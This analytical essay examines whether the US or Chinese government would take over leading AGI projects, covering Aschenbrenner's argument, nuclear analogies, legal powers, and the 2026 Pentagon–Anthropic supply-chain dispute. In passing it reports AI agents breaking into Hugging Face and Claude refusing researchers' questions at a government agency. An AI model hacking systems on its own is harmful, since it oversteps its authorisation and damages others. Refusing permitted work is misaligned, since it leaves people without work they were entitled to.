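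So it is reasonable to conclude that no army, agency or trading firm has built a large new site and trained a leading model there with hundreds of well-known researchers. This conclusion is firmer for the United States, where many people monitor data centres, than for China. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a project with 16,000 chips, though such a project would need extraordinary methods to be ahead. It is almost no evidence about whether three mathematicians are keeping an algorithm secret, or about what a known company runs in its own data centres.

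Governments could also know about a secret AGI project without saying so publicly. A spy agency that discovered a rival's project would have good reasons to keep quiet, both to protect its source and to avoid alarming the public.

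## Whether governments would take over before the finish

A government that discovers a leading AI project could take it over instead of racing it. The company would still be the first to build AGI, but under state control. Taking over a project is much easier than building AGI independently, because officials wouldn't have to train a model or recruit the researchers who can.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that large powers might monitor or take over the leading projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for an online reading group. He thought this would be easy with a very large project and hard with a small secret one. But authorities might miss the danger, for instance if companies and academics resisted the idea that their research was dangerous.

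The leading projects turned out to be enormous and public, so officials don't have to search for them. In a comment on the summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a state was much more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing the world's resources. The state would still have to act before the firm had used its lead.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

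Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that the American government would step in. He set it out in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He presents it mainly as a prediction, though he also thinks a government project is the only sane option. His argument has four steps:

1. Superintelligence would follow soon after AGI, and a lead of a few months could decide a war.
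2. Officials will come to believe this, probably after AI does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems on its own.
3. They will conclude that a start-up can't protect such a system from foreign spies, and that no chief executive should command it.
4. The government will therefore take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expects officials to act late. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding and at first got only $6,000. The full-scale American project began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner also recalls early 2020, when New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10 per cent of the economy.

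These examples show that a frightened government can act on a huge scale. But more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale project, which weakens the argument. If an intelligence explosion took months, a company could control AGI and profit from it before a government that slow acted.

Aschenbrenner compares the takeover he has in mind to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so it needn't involve soldiers or a change of owner. The laboratories might more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could still sell civilian products later, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner admits that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction. American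 companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but they can never legally possess a finished one.

Such a broad prediction is hard to prove wrong, because almost any large contract with OpenAI could count as "some form of government AGI project". A stricter test is whether officials could decide what the system does when the company objects. By that test, paying to use a model doesn't by itself give the Pentagon control of it.

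The security argument is probably his best reason for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Publicly known thefts are much less serious. Even if the claim is true, the government could help guard a laboratory's data centres without directing its research.

His argument about command is weaker. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also worries about leaving such decisions to one person. But she points out that an American president can already order a nuclear launch alone, and that some members of Congress want to limit this power. A government takeover could therefore just move control from one person to another.

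Aschenbrenner would answer that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the laboratories' own safeguards failed their first test. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's leading officials. The Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent, since Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

Some of what he expected has happened. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in classified government systems. Officials noticed, but neither event led them to merge the laboratories or take charge of one. His deadline has not passed, so he could still be right about the outcome, but he seems to have overestimated how much a frightening demonstration alone would push officials to act.

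### Is AGI like the atomic bomb?

The comparison with the Manhattan Project has spread beyond Aschenbrenner. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It mainly proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI and data-centre companies, with priority for their supplies. Companies would still have built the AGI, and the proposal did not specify who would control it. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Researchers use the comparison too, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history.

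The comparison fits poorly on ownership. In 1942 no industry sold atomic bombs and the US government was the only buyer, so it could pay for the whole project and own the result without taking over anyone's business. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post notes that companies such as DuPont and Chrysler worked on the bomb, but the state was clearly in charge. It says that in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science, the American state has become "a mere tenant" of technology companies. This is exaggerated, since the department has its own laboratories and supercomputers, but it does depend on the companies' models.

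Today's laboratories sell their models around the world. A government that took over a laboratory and stopped those sales would lose the revenue that pays for the research. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money, and Anthropic alone now spends about that much on computing in a year. The United States could afford to replace the lost revenue, but Congress would have to provide the money. The government could instead keep selling older models, but it would then be running a large international business.

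Nuclear weapons and AI models also differ in how much a small lead is worth. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even one old bomb changes how other countries treat it. The value of AI rises more gradually. A state that seized a laboratory four months ahead of its rivals would gain a four-month lead, which might not justify the disruption. Aschenbrenner would reply that four months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

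One online critic accepted most of Aschenbrenner's premises in 2024 but still rejected the idea of a government takeover. He pointed out that armies need electricity, steel and computers to fight, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry. They keep the final steps secret, such as the design of a bomber, and leave the rest of the supply chain open. AI might work the same way. A military could rent the same model as everyone else and keep its own software and data secret. That software may matter a great deal. In one test at the time, GPT-4 solved about 2 per cent of the programming problems, while Devin, an AI agent made of a model with extra software around it, solved 14 to 23 per cent.

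Another participant replied that electricity has nothing comparable to model weights, which a thief can copy, so the government has a much stronger reason to guard a laboratory than a power station. A third thought governments might not take AGI seriously until it already existed and too many people had the means to build it.

The critic has been mostly right so far, since the Pentagon and the NSA buy commercial models and adapt them. But the comparison with electricity leaves out that an AI company can set conditions on how an army uses its product, such as which weapons may run on it. Power companies don't normally do this, and the difference became important in 2026.

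### Would rivals allow a national project?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised a different objection in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that an American bid for superintelligence would provoke sabotage. According to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, superintelligence might produce weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, so powerful states would not accept falling far behind. These states could find and attack the project's data centres. They could also put pressure on the many researchers at American laboratories who have relatives in rival countries.

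This is a strong argument against announcing a race for military dominance. It has less bearing on who should own the laboratories, because a rival that feared a superintelligence would have the same reason to sabotage a private company about to build one. An attack on American data centres could also start a war, so a rival might hesitate until it was too late. Fear of sabotage could even lead to a government takeover, since Aschenbrenner's reasons for government involvement include protecting data centres from attack.

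### What the US government can already do

Officials have many ways to influence a company without owning it. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) lists the ways the government influences defence contractors, most of which could also apply to AI companies.

| Means | What the government can do | What it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | set conditions as a customer and place staff at the supplier | access and some information |
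| Defense Production Act | put its own orders first and require companies to disclose what they can make | access and information |
| Classification and security clearances | decide who may work on secret projects and what they may reveal | control over people and information |
| Export rules | restrict what foreigners may buy or learn | control over who else gets the technology |
| Foreign investment reviews | block foreign owners or limit their votes | influence over ownership |
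| Full ownership | choose the people who run the company | control |

Contracts give governments less leverage over AI companies than over arms makers. Lockheed Martin can't sell a stealth fighter without the government's permission, and the Pentagon is its main customer. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth a tiny part of its revenue. A company can give up a customer that small, although it could also lose business with defence contractors.

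The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, is more forceful. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 probably took about five times that. The rule only gave the government information, not control over the models, and President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025. The Act also lets officials require companies to fill government orders first. Whether officials could use it to make a laboratory retrain a model or remove its safety limits is much less clear. The laboratory could argue that this was a new product, not faster delivery of an existing one.

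American law treats the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private research. No equivalent law covers AI. If Congress passed one, officials could, without buying any shares in a laboratory, stop it from publishing or selling its best models.

Outright seizure is the hardest to do lawfully. In 1952 President Truman took over most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. Congress could give a president that authority, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners a fair price. Buying part of a company is easier but may bring little control. In August 2025 the US government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel without taking a seat on its board.

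Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to political attack than arms makers are. Arms makers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and putting factories in politically important districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for their lost jobs.

His remedy is to let people around the world buy shares, so that many powerful people would lose money if a government seized the company. He adds that American nationalisation would exclude about 96 per cent of humanity from ownership. Anthropic's public share sale is a step toward his model. But having shareholders did not stop Truman from seizing the steel companies, and he gave up control only after the owners went to court and won.

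### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test so far was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

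When the talks failed, the Pentagon chose to exclude Anthropic rather than try to compel it to supply the model on the Pentagon's terms. On 3 March 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let him ban its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results.

In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the judge also found the designation unconstitutional because it punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

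The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the law in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington judges therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. They thought it was enough that the company's training could limit what the Pentagon could do with the model.

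Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. That fear is reasonable for an army, but it is a better reason to choose another supplier than to label an American company a security risk.

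The designation cut off the Pentagon's own access to Anthropic's models and gave it no control over them. Officials who believed that Claude was about to become a decisive weapon would hardly have driven Anthropic away. This and the NSA's decision to keep using Mythos as a customer during the dispute count against Aschenbrenner's prediction, at least for now.

The dispute also supports part of his argument, because the Pentagon refused to let a company decide how it could use AI in war. The ruling may give officials a way to enforce that refusal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that agencies could use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions hinder the government. Laboratories that saw what happened to Anthropic may accept the Pentagon's terms without contesting them. If so, the government would gain some control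 over how it uses their models, but still have none over how the laboratories build them.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. He noted that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

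Around the time the dispute came to a head, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this didn't seem very likely on the current path. He wanted a close partnership between governments and AI companies instead. His remarks suggest that at least one laboratory's leader might not resist the kind of merger Aschenbrenner describes, though he may have been more open to the idea because he didn't expect it to happen.

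### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026, after the incidents and pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, the White House was paying much more attention to the laboratories. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called morally binding. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the work.

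The accord covers only information, which goes first to auditors the companies hire. It gives officials no right to stop a training run or decide who may use a model. It might even make a takeover less likely, because Congress has less reason to step in if companies appear to police themselves. But if an auditor reported something alarming, officials would have a much better basis for acting than they have now.

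A few days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its other members. The force is to coordinate federal agencies so that the United States keeps its lead, and it must report within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. It will also consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and other groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

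The choice of Clayton brings the Force closer to Aschenbrenner's prediction than anything before it. He expected the national security agencies to take the lead, and the director of national intelligence oversees them. But coordinating agencies doesn't give anyone authority over a company. So far the Force has mainly improved the flow of information within the government and between officials and the laboratories. Its report could recommend going further, though Trump says AI development can't be held back, and he doesn't share the fears that would justify drastic action.

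The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), by the law firm Bracewell, says the task force's duties include coordinating AI investigations, advising on new laws and keeping in touch with Clayton's group. The task force focuses mainly on foreign agents, criminals and fraud. Prosecutors could act against a laboratory that broke the law, but the task force has no role in running one.

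In early December, officials met representatives of the AI companies to discuss the accord. According to iDNES.cz, the companies promised to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. They also want the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. These are plans for better supervision of private companies, which suggests that no takeover is imminent.

That autumn, some commentators wanted the government to go further and nationalise the laboratories. Their proposals have not changed who has control, access or information. Nationalisation would need support from Congress and a president willing to run the companies, and Trump has mostly tried to help them stay ahead of China. A serious accident could quickly change what is politically possible, as the pandemic did in 2020. Without one, the government seems more likely to tighten its conditions on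 the companies than to buy them.

### How the Chinese state directs its companies

China's government has less need to own a laboratory to control it. Companies must register public chatbots with the authorities before releasing them, and a 2017 law requires organisations to support the intelligence services. Many large companies also have Communist Party committees. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 per cent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received a seat on its board. These arrangements give officials information and, when they want it, a say in what a company does.

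The Chinese authorities can act suddenly. In November 2020 regulators halted the public share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in a speech. An American company could have gone to court, as Anthropic did, but Ant had no realistic chance of getting a Chinese court to overrule the Party.

Chinese officials would therefore find it easier than American officials to take control of a company's AGI, but they would still have to recognise it in time. If DeepSeek published the weights of an AGI before officials stepped in, seizing the company would not recover the copies that others had already downloaded.
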